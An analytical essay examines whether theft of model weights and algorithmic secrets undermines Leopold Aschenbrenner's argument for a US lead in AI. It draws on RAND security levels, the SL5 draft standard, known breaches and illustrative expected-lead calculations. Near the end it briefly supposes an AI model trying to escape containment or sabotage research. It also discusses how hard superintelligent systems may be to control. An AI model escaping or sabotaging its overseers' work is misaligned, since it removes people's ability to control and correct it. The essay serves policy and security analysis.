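# Does weight theft undercut the race for a lead in Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"?

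## What the essay says about the lead and about theft

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024) is a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner about how artificial intelligence might develop up to 2030 and how the United States should respond. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. He released the book-length manuscript on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). By then OpenAI had fired him, and he launched the essays alongside an investment fund (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*).

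Aschenbrenner's firm, Situational Awareness LP, invests in companies that develop AI and companies that AI may help or harm, so he has a stake in some of his forecasts about fast progress. It is harder to see a financial motive behind his complaints about security, but outsiders cannot easily check his picture of life inside the labs. He writes that he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

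Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, well before China does. But he also thinks China could easily steal most of what it needs from American labs. If he is right about the theft, American spending on AI may advance China's progress nearly as fast as America's own, which makes the purpose of the race unclear.

Both claims depend on a forecast about timing. Aschenbrenner uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the work of an AI researcher, and in 2024 he thought it "strikingly plausible" by 2027. In his chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, what happens next depends on how many copies of such a model the labs could run. He supposes a fleet equal to tens of millions of Nvidia's A100 chips, each costing about a dollar an hour. At the 2024 price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought some 33,000 tokens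 (fragments of words), so the fleet would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute thinks 6,000 an hour, so the fleet would do the thinking of roughly 200 million people, or 100 million if the labs kept half the chips for experiments.

These automated AI researchers would look for better training methods. Human researchers had been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. Aschenbrenner expects the automated ones to fit a decade of such gains, a factor of 100,000, into a year or less. He guesses that research would go ten times faster, even with a million times more labour, because experiments need computing power, which would still be scarce. The result would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid passage from AGI to superintelligence, which he expects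 to be over before 2030.

### Why he wants a long lead

In these essays, a lead is the amount of time by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's. The China chapter of *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological gap can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, guided weapons and stealth, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

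Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a gap of the same kind, because billions of superhuman researchers would develop a century's worth of military technology in under a decade. He thinks the advantage would extend even to nuclear forces, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. A lead of months might suffice if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

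The Gulf War is good evidence for what a gap of decades in weapons technology does, but it doesn't show how many years of AI lead would produce such a gap, and most of the argument depends on that. Aschenbrenner concedes that frictions could slow things down and that nobody knows the limits of science. He was also a little more guarded in an interview on the day the essays were released, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. There he was fairly confident that a country with superintelligence would have a decisive advantage once it had two years and working robots, and said an earlier one was possible.

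Aschenbrenner expects that any treaty to slow the race to superintelligence would fail, despite the danger, because "breakout" would be too easy. He compares the problem to nuclear arms control. When the superpowers cut their arsenals from about 60,000 warheads to 10,000, a cheat who built another 10,000 would have gained very little, since each side could still destroy the other. If they had cut to zero, the first cheat to build a bomb would have had a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks a pause just short of superintelligence would be like the zero case. A country that secretly resumed work and got three months ahead might win outright, and each government would know that the other was making the same calculation.

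Patel reasonably objected that satellites can see a large data centre, its power use reveals it, and unlike a submarine it cannot move, so the other side could spot a breakout and destroy the site. Aschenbrenner did not dispute that governments could watch each other in this way. He replied that the vulnerability makes matters worse, because a country about to lose would have every reason to strike first, and the leader might have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centres. This is a serious worry about stability, but the part of his breakout argument that relies on secrecy is still weakened, because a crash programme that needs a giant data centre is hard to hide.

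With a treaty out of reach, Aschenbrenner puts his hope for safety in a "healthy lead", about two years in his example. Suppose that halfway through the intelligence explosion the researchers no longer trust their methods for controlling the new systems and want six months to work on them. A country that is two years ahead can take the six months and still be 18 months ahead. A country that is two months ahead would end up four months behind, so he thinks it would almost certainly not stop. It also could not easily shift computing power from making models stronger to making them safe. The two-year figure is loose, since he elsewhere contrasts one to two years with one to two months, and he told Patel that even six months would make a huge difference. Whatever the figure, a lead helps with safety only if it is longer than the delay that safety requires.

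Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to use its lead to make a deal with China. Once it is clear to both governments that the United States will win, Washington would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He compares this with the offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. In the interview he added a cap on each side's computing power, perhaps enforced by AI systems. China would negotiate because it had no chance of winning, and the United States would make the offer because it feared a last-minute attack. Patel wondered why China would wait for the offer instead of invading Taiwan or blowing up a data centre, and Aschenbrenner agreed that it might do such things. The deal also requires a lead that both sides can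 see and believe in, and he told Patel that the deal is possible only "if we lock it down".

### What a thief could take

Aschenbrenner names two things the labs must protect. The first is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. In his security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he compares the theft of AGI weights to the Nazis' getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. He does not think the theft of OpenAI's GPT-4 would have mattered much, because the model was not very powerful and its weights do not contain the recipe for its successor. He thinks theft becomes dangerous with AGI, but he expects the protection to take years to build, so the labs would have to start long before they have AGI.

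The second asset is algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training better models or for training them with less computing power. Aschenbrenner thinks they need strong protection years before the weights do, because the labs were already working out the methods for AGI in 2024. He thinks having these secrets is worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithmic progress is worth a factor of 10 after two years and 100 after four, and he expects other gains on top. His estimate therefore assumes that American labs would be some years ahead in their methods if nobody stole from them. By comparison, he estimates that American export controls on chips raise the cost of computing for Chinese labs perhaps threefold.

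Aschenbrenner also thinks that more computing power could not replace one secret. The labs were running out of internet text to train on, and he expected them to get past this "data wall" with new techniques, such as letting models learn from their own attempts at problems. He thought China would be stuck without those techniques. Patel doubted this. He asked why Chinese researchers wouldn't find the idea themselves at about the same time, as inventors often do, if it is simple enough to steal in a conversation.

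"I don't know," Aschenbrenner began, and then told a story from the Second World War. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, found that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor, and the physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade him not to publish. Soon afterwards the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly. With no American result to correct him, the German project chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner regards as the mistake that doomed it. The story shows that withholding one measurement can matter a great deal, but it depends on a rival making an error and doesn't show how often that happens. If Chinese labs would reach the same methods within a few months anyway, even perfect secrecy wouldn't give the United States the two-year lead that the plan calls for.

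Aschenbrenner thinks the theft would be trivially easy. He cites the American indictment of a Google employee who took AI code by pasting it into Apple Notes and exporting the notes as PDFs. He considers Google probably the best protected of the AI companies. He also describes thousands of people with access to the key secrets, almost no background checks, and researchers who talk at parties. From this he forecast that the labs would leak key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, between June 2025 and June 2026. The indictment is solid evidence, but it concerns one man's theft of code, and readers mostly have to trust Aschenbrenner on the rest.

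### The stolen AI researcher

In the scenario that worries Aschenbrenner most, an American lab has trained a model that can do AI research, and China steals its weights just before the intelligence explosion begins. Even if China was far behind and its scientists don't understand how the model was made, the model can do the research for them. China runs it on as many chips as it has, and Aschenbrenner expects it to have a great many. This gives China its own intelligence explosion and ends the American lead.

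A lead of months could be decisive, so China has reason to skip the precautions that a careful American project would take. The American government sees this and is afraid to pause too, so neither side takes the six months for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks this would be true even if the United States won narrowly, because nobody could have stopped during the race to check whether the systems were under control.

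The damage from a theft depends on when it happens. An ordinary model would be out of date in a year or so, but a thief who takes an automated AI researcher can use it to make the next model and the one after that. The weights may also be hardest to guard at that point, because labs would want to run their new researchers on every available chip, including the large fleets that normally serve customers. Aschenbrenner worries that those fleets would have much weaker protection than the clusters used for training.

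Aschenbrenner lists the trillions of dollars, the industrial mobilisation and the work of the best minds, and writes that "none of that matters" if China can simply steal the weights or the key secrets. In *The Project*, the chapter where he predicts a government-led AGI effort by 2027 or 2028, he says that on the current course Americans "may as well give up" on having an AGI effort. If the United States were close to superintelligence but still years from having its security ready, he argues, it would have to either press ahead and deliver the result to China, or wait for the security work to finish and risk losing the lead. He proposes securing the labs first and early so that the United States never faces this choice.

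That answer is a recommendation, and the essays mix recommendations with forecasts so freely that the two are easy to confuse. Aschenbrenner expects AGI by 2027, an all-out Chinese effort, the leak within two years and the government project. He says his main claim about the project is descriptive. His recommendations include that "America must lead", as he puts it in *Parting Thoughts*. He also wants locked-down labs, part of the lead used for safety, and an offer to China at the end. He presents the forecasts as the single most likely course of events and says he has almost certainly got important parts wrong.

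Patel asked Aschenbrenner to imagine a world in which the labs had locked down their secrets. Aschenbrenner said that the labs probably wouldn't do so, and that "we're probably going to live in the bad world." When Patel asked why he was so confident, Aschenbrenner said that he wasn't, but that "it's just not happening."

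## The charge that the plan defeats itself, and the security-first answer

Aschenbrenner's pessimism about security leaves his plan open to criticism. If American labs will probably go on leaking, a costly national effort to build superintelligence faster seems likely to help China. Some critics see a contradiction in this, others think he has the steps in the wrong order, and others think a race gives China more reason to steal.

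### Whether the two claims contradict each other

*Situational Awareness* argues that America must build a long lead and that China can steal whatever America builds. These claims seem to conflict, because a lead that a rival can copy doesn't last. But they are consistent if America fixes security first, and Aschenbrenner makes the lead depend on security. His security chapter ends by warning that almost nothing else will matter, for competition or for safety, unless the country fixes security soon.

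In June 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, showed Aschenbrenner a draft of his response to the essays. Aschenbrenner confirmed to him that he was not arguing that the race is all that matters and the United States should do everything in its power to win it. In Mowshowitz's restatement of the plan, government-grade security comes first and makes it possible to hold a lead.

The security-first answer meets the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't address what to do if the labs stay insecure, and Aschenbrenner told Patel that they probably would. He thinks an insecure American project leads to a neck-and-neck race, and that such a race carries the greatest risk of self-destruction. A reader who accepts both his premises and his forecast about security could reasonably conclude that the United States should not speed up.

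### Building before the labs are secure

Harjas (2026) comes to that conclusion in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. American labs often justify their push for a lead by pointing to China, but he thinks a state's hackers could easily steal the labs' secrets, since security startups have broken into labs within hours. The theft of a superhuman automated researcher would erase the American advantage at the worst possible moment and leave the labs no lead to use for safety work. He argues that it makes no sense for America to let the labs push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states.

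Aschenbrenner shares nearly every premise here, but he would have the labs keep building while they are still insecure and start a crash security programme at once, whereas Harjas would have them stop advancing until they are secure. Harjas's case is strongest for the automated researcher and weaker for ordinary models, which soon go out of date. But if algorithmic secrets leak continuously, as Aschenbrenner believes, even ordinary progress moves both countries forward together, which leaves the gap unchanged and gives everyone less time to work on safety.

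Aschenbrenner's main argument about speed is aimed at a different opponent, someone who would skip strict security because it slows research. He supposes that it slows a lab's research by 10%. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, because each lab has a commercial reason to refuse the slowdown while its competitors pull ahead, but the country does better if every lab accepts it. The country would then keep 90% of its algorithmic progress as an edge over China, instead of working at full speed and losing the entire edge to leaks. He adds that the government will demand a crackdown sooner or later, and that labs that have tightened security gradually will lose less time than labs starting from nothing.

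Aschenbrenner also rejects the hope that America could stay narrowly ahead by moving faster, even after losing its secrets. China may be able to build more computing power, and he thinks it would find a 100-gigawatt cluster much easier to build. It may also be less cautious, so it might win with models that only equal America's. Even if America won narrowly, it would have little time for safety. Russia, Iran and North Korea could also steal the same files, and a lead over China would not prevent that.

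This argument is a good case for paying for security, but it doesn't show that the labs should keep advancing until they have it. It also compares two extremes, secrets fully kept and secrets instantly lost, while real labs are likely to fall somewhere in between.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that after 36 months of work the United States would be 24 months ahead if nobody stole anything, and that a successful theft would cut the lead to 2 months. If security slowed American research by 10% over that period, the lead without a theft would shrink by 3.6 months, to 20.4 months.

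Let *p* be the chance of theft and *L* the lead in months if no theft occurs. If theft leaves a lead of 2 months, the expected lead is (1 − *p*) × *L* + *p* × 2. With no added security, a 24-month lead and an 80% chance of theft give an expected lead of 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 2, or 6.4 months.

| | Chance of theft | Lead without a theft | Expected lead | Chance of keeping the long lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
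| No added security | 80% | 24 months | 6.4 months | 20% |
| Weak security | 60% | 20.4 months | 9.4 months | 40% |
| Strong security | 10% | 20.4 months | 18.6 months | 90% |

Strong security is worth having if the chance of theft without it is above about 25%. If that chance is 80%, even weak security is worth having, because a programme with the same 10% cost would break even if it lowered the chance only from 80% to 76%.

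Going faster does little for a leader whose weights are likely to be stolen. At an 80% chance of theft, each extra month gained adds only 0.2 months to the expected lead, because four times out of five the thief gets the benefit too. Cutting the chance of theft by one percentage point would add slightly more than that extra month does.

Without security, the United States in this example ends up with a lead of either 24 months or 2, never the 6.4-month average. Aschenbrenner wants the lead to leave room for a six-month safety pause, which is possible with 24 months but not with 2. The chance that the country can pause is therefore 20% without security and 90% with strong security.

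The result also depends on the lead being long. If the lead without theft or added security were only six months, the 3.6 months spent on security would be more than the time it saved, and the expected lead would fall from 2.8 months to about 2.4. On these numbers, strong security lengthens the expected lead only if the lead without theft or added security would be more than about 6.6 months. Even with a shorter lead, there would be other reasons to keep the weights from terrorists and rogue states.

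### Pressing ahead or waiting

Aschenbrenner fears that if security comes late, the labs will have to choose between pressing ahead and waiting. The same invented numbers can be used to compare these options. Suppose the labs stop work until strong security is ready, the chance of theft then falls from 80% to 10%, and China keeps advancing on its own. Waiting gives a longer expected lead than pressing ahead if the stop lasts less than about 17 months. A one-year stop leaves an expected lead of 11 months. A two-year stop uses up the whole lead, while pressing ahead leaves a one-in-five chance of keeping it.

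So Harjas's advice is sound if the labs can be ready within about a year, but much harder to follow if they need several years. Aschenbrenner expects them to need several, because he thinks secure hardware and new cluster designs require multiple rounds of trial and error.

His forecasts since then leave little time to improve security. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he predicted superintelligence in 2028, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) reports that he also put overall AI progress at 1.5 to 2 times its former pace, partly because AI already helps with the research, and expected roughly three years' worth of progress in 2027. If these forecasts and his estimate for security are both right, a lab that hasn't already done much of the security work will soon have to choose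 between pressing ahead without it and waiting.

Waiting might hurt the American lead less than Aschenbrenner fears. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can run its frontier research below full speed without losing its lead. He puts the American lead in research at only a few months, but thinks the country has about nine times China's computing power for AI and is years ahead in building it up. Parrack is writing about slowing down for safety, but his reasoning also applies to a delay for security, since a few months without new training methods wouldn't reduce America's computing power. It applies less well if China can outbuild the United States, as Aschenbrenner expects.

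Parrack's estimate also suggests that the United States would still have to win the 24-month lead in the illustration. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop China from evading export controls and from copying American models through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

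### Whether a race invites the theft

The illustration treats the chance of theft as fixed, but a race could raise it. Aschenbrenner calls it a "saving grace" that the Chinese government probably doesn't yet take AGI fully seriously and so isn't trying its hardest to steal it. American security only has to stay ahead of China's efforts as they grow. He thinks private companies could probably protect themselves against ordinary economic espionage, and he wants them to add much stricter measures with the government's help over the following years.

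This hope is compatible with his forecast of an all-out Chinese effort, because he expects that effort to come later. But he also expects rapid advances, soaring AI revenue and trillion-dollar computing clusters to prompt that effort. So the American build-up he wants would shorten the time available to secure it. If the build-up also raised the chance of theft under strong security from 10% to 60%, the expected lead in the illustration would fall from 18.6 months to 9.4.

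Richard Hanania, a political commentator, worried in 2024 that the essay itself might alert China to the importance of AGI. He thinks governments often copy their peers instead of working out what is best for them. For instance, when a Chinese scientist made the first gene-edited babies, China imprisoned him and did not start a national programme, which Hanania attributes to no other country having one. He thought China might likewise neglect AGI unless American officials began to treat AI as mainly a matter of national security. He suggested improving security at the labs quietly. When Patel raised the same worry, Aschenbrenner conceded that the trade-off was difficult and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him.

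Hanania's advice makes sense for the early measures, which labs could take without much publicity, but the later ones, such as fortified data centres and security clearances for whole research teams, would be much harder to hide. Chinese interest in American AI also predates the essay, since the Google employee in Aschenbrenner's example took the company's code in 2022 and 2023. A *New Yorker* profile by Stephen Witt, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), listed Chinese spying on AI companies among the essay's predictions that had come true by November 2026. This makes the "saving grace" harder to rely on, though it doesn't show that the essay or the race caused the spying.

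Katzke and Futerman (2024) take this further in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Any government that saw a rival about to build superintelligence would then have strong reason to steal the work or attack the project. They think perfect security is impossible because people make mistakes, take bribes and change their minds. They note that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The strictest security measures could also drive away talented researchers and concentrate the project in a few sites, where a single strike could do more damage.

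Katzke and Futerman therefore pose a dilemma. If espionage is possible, China may keep pace with the American project, and if it isn't, China may attack the project instead. This is a serious problem for the security-first answer, because preventing theft could increase the risk of war. But the dilemma leaves out other possible outcomes. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that theft might negate only some of the lead, and a government may doubt that an attack would work or fear the retaliation. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China is also partly meant to prevent such an attack.

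Katzke and Futerman prefer that both countries agree not to build superintelligence. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that the other side holds back, a country can expect 10*q* points from holding back and 1 + *q* from racing. It should therefore hold back whenever *q* is above one in nine, so verification would not have to be perfect.

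The 2 points for racing alone matter most here. The value is low because Katzke and Futerman expect even a lone racer to risk war, loss of control over its systems and the end of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner thinks a country far enough ahead could manage these dangers, and if racing alone were worth more than 10 points, each side would want to cheat. Theft makes his view harder to defend, because a country whose work a rival can steal may not keep its lead for long.

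### Security without the race

Mowshowitz agreed with Aschenbrenner about lab security more than about anything else in the essays, and thought the security advice was sound even if the rest was wrong. But he opposed speeding up American progress towards superintelligence. Better security would be necessary to change his mind but not enough, mainly because he expected superintelligent systems to be much harder to control than Aschenbrenner expected.

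He gave perhaps a 40% chance of solving the control problem with a large lead, huge resources and several extra years, and about 10% with little time, though he warned that he held these numbers loosely. If the long lead in the illustration gives a 40% chance and the short one 10%, the overall chance of success is 16% without security and 37% with strong security. The 40% is probably generous, since the long lead is 20 months, less than the several years he had in mind. Strong security more than doubles the chance of success on these numbers, but the project would still be more likely to fail than succeed.

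On this view, a lead is worth racing for only in a fairly narrow range of cases. If the control problem is easy, the United States doesn't need the extra time, and if it is too hard, a year or two won't save anyone. Mowshowitz (2026) does not dismiss the value of being ahead, however. In December 2026, he warned in *AI #197* that unexpected AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. After his exchange with Aschenbrenner, Mowshowitz reported that Aschenbrenner too would reach very different conclusions if he were pessimistic enough about control.

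## Evidence on whether the labs can be secured in time

Putting security first works only if the protection is ready before the labs train a model worth stealing. Most of the evidence on whether it will be is expert judgement, because labs keep the details of their defences secret. A few known break-ins and the history of the atomic bomb provide some further evidence.

### What state-proof security requires

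The non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts and proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Aschenbrenner calls RAND's report the best public resource on securing model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
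| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | A programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights kept on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

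Aschenbrenner's "state-proof" security corresponds to SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. An unnamed expert in Situational Awareness similarly thought that China could probably steal AGI weights even after an all-out private security effort, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%.

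That figure is one guess from a very wide range. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 also doesn't guarantee a single-digit chance of theft, since RAND requires only a plausible claim that it would stop most such operations. Even a system with a 90% chance of stopping each attempt would have a 41% chance of failing at least once in five independent attempts.

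The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the labs, is trying to turn the top level into a practical standard. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion. The draft keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that has no outside connection. All code must pass tests and carry a digital signature before it can run there.

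A physical limit on the speed of each enclave's outgoing connection is meant to keep the weights in even if the other defences fail. This works because the files are so large. Two terabytes of weights, for example, would take about 23 days to copy out at one megabyte a second, which gives the lab time to notice.

Such a limit does little to protect algorithmic secrets, which may be only a few lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack them and notes that a brief conversation can give some secrets away. Aschenbrenner still thinks labs can defend these secrets, because only dozens of people need the full details of any one breakthrough. He points out that trading firms protect secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour. The comparison is encouraging, but trading firms don't usually have to withstand the full effort of a foreign intelligence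 service.

### How far the labs have to go

Aschenbrenner reported in 2024 that Google DeepMind, perhaps the best-protected lab, admitted it was at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He interpreted that scale as matching RAND's five security levels, which would put DeepMind at about SL1.

In *Security* (May 2025), Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a somewhat better picture. She estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own informal estimate. If it was right, most leading labs were at least two levels short of SL5.

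The Task Force's goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues say that secure chips take years to develop and that current ones fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and commercial chip makers don't plan for physical attacks. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough.

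The models worth stealing may arrive at about the same time as SL5, or earlier. Thiergart and colleagues report that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI may be one or two years from building its own successor. If either forecast is right, SL5 could be late even if the Task Force meets its goal.

Some of the people behind these assessments are colleagues. Dan Lahav, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, co-founded Irregular, which sells security services to AI labs. Two of his colleagues there contributed to the SL5 draft. They are well placed to judge the labs' security, but agreement between their assessments is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

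### What the labs have promised

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also recommends roughly SL4 for models that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

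These models are close to the automated AI researcher whose theft Aschenbrenner fears most, but the Task Force thinks a lab nearing that point needs SL5. SL4 is designed to withstand a state's standard operations, but a government that understood what such a model could do would probably make stealing it a top priority.

Neither company promises to reach even SL4 unilaterally. Google says the whole field would have to adopt its recommendation, and it may accept weaker security if it at least matches what other developers apply to similar models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It does plan ambitious research on defences against the best-resourced attackers, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that two such projects had begun by April 2026.

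*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's old policy made stronger promises, including required protections and a commitment to pause. Anthropic says it changed the policy because if a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument about a tragedy of the commons among the labs.

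The labs may soon need SL4 by their own standards. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation. If the upper end of the estimate in Aschenbrenner's November 2026 letter is right, the industry is already close to that threshold.

### What the known break-ins show

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, the Google employee in Aschenbrenner's example, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The stolen files concerned the chips and supercomputing systems that Google uses for AI, and did not include the weights of a leading model. Aschenbrenner thinks Google caught Ding only because he made other mistakes, such as starting a prominent company in China.

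The case shows that an employee could take valuable AI secrets out of a company with strong security, but not how often this happens. Insiders remain a weak point. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats that one of its security standards covers.

A break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 came closer to the theft that Aschenbrenner described. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that researchers from Hacktron AI, a three-person security startup, used Anthropic's Claude to reach the company's private code. 吕 (2026) adds in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* that it took them less than 72 hours. OpenAI had authorised this kind of testing through a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, and paid them $6,500.

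Hacktron's team got into OpenAI's main code repository, which holds much of the code behind its algorithms but no model weights. OpenAI said the team had read only a limited amount, and the team stopped when they realised they could see sensitive material. So the break-in doesn't show that Hacktron could have copied everything, and it is little evidence of how well OpenAI guards its weights. But it is strong evidence that algorithmic secrets were still exposed two years after Aschenbrenner's warning, since a state's hackers have far more people and money than Hacktron does.

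OpenAI fixed the flaws and, according to 吕, moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defence for a time. Those engineers found and repaired several other serious problems. The company could evidently improve its security quickly once it made this a priority, at least against ordinary flaws.

AI is also making attacks easier. Joshua Saxe, a security executive quoted in 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, thinks that until 2025 only a few thousand people had the skill to find such flaws, and that AI agents are now spreading it to others. RAND defines its levels by the attackers they stop, so a lab could fall to a lower level without changing anything. AI can help defenders too, for example by checking large amounts of code for flaws.

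### Thefts that nobody has reported

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading model's weights. By 2024, RAND knew of one permanent leak of a model that then ranked among the best, and possibly a second. Those models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak is known to have been a state operation.

This silence is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a skilled thief may leave no trace and a lab that discovers a theft may not announce it. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its AI. OpenAI's managers told employees that April but decided not to tell the public, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*.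 The public learned of the breach from the *New York Times* more than a year after it happened.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, and a 20% chance that the public would know by now if it had. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 44%.

For the same reason, it is hard to judge Aschenbrenner's forecast that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China between June 2025 and June 2026. That period has passed, but neither Ding's files nor the Hacktron break-in shows such a leak, because Ding took his files before the forecast and Hacktron was not working for China. A *New Yorker* profile counted Chinese spying among his successful predictions, but spies can be active without obtaining the key breakthroughs.

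Aschenbrenner was right that the secrets would remain easy to reach, but whether China took them is still unknown. Progress at Chinese labs can't settle the question by itself, because the labs could have made the same discoveries independently or used distillation.

### What the atomic bomb can teach

Aschenbrenner's example of Fermi's unpublished graphite result gives some reason to think secrecy can work, but only a few people had to keep that one result secret, and Germany had no known spy among them.

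The Manhattan Project is closer to what a national AGI project would look like. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The FBI checked their backgrounds, and the scientists at Los Alamos lived on a closed site with little outside contact. Even so, two of the physicists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of it.

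Heavy government security at Los Alamos failed to stop Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, trusted insiders who wanted to help the Soviet Union. That is a bad sign for algorithmic secrets, which a researcher can also carry out in memory. Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, though, and a lab can make them harder to copy out by limiting outgoing data, a defence that had no equivalent at Los Alamos.

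The theft also didn't end the American lead at once. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one, partly because the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium. A country that steals a finished model doesn't have to produce anything comparable before using it, if it already has enough chips.

### The cost, and the government's part

Aschenbrenner's measures are stricter than RAND's in some ways. He wants all research staff to have security clearances, work in secure government-style rooms, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He also wants the clusters that run models to be as secure as the ones that train them. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work, told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not require a whole organisation to work in such rooms, because most lab work doesn't need direct access to a leading model's weights. The measures differ partly because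 RAND's levels protect weights, while Aschenbrenner also wants to protect what researchers know.

Vetting staff would be difficult. By one count, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and AI Frontiers doubts that the government could complete checks on many of them. Thiergart thinks American clearances are too slow for the industry and that the usual strict separation of teams would reduce productivity too much. She prefers a new vetting system that would let labs keep foreign researchers.

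Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how much security would slow research overall. Aschenbrenner supposes 10%. The measures that reduced productivity the most were also the most controversial among RAND's experts. In the earlier example, which assumed a 24-month lead, strong security would still lengthen the expected lead unless it slowed research by almost half. With a six-month lead, a slowdown of only about 9% would cancel the benefit.

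State-proof security would slow safety research too. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, so under the SL5 draft they would work inside the enclaves, where new code must wait for approval. If this made them 30% slower, a six-month safety pause would produce about four months' worth of work. But many of these defences would also help contain a model that tried to escape or sabotage research, and a lab that loses its lead to theft may be unable to pause.

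Aschenbrenner thinks only the American government can provide this level of protection. It can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres and draw on the National Security Agency's expertise. He admits that the government's record is imperfect, and his list of successful spying includes the theft of 22 million of its security-clearance files. The government-led Project he predicts would therefore make better protection possible but wouldn't guarantee it.

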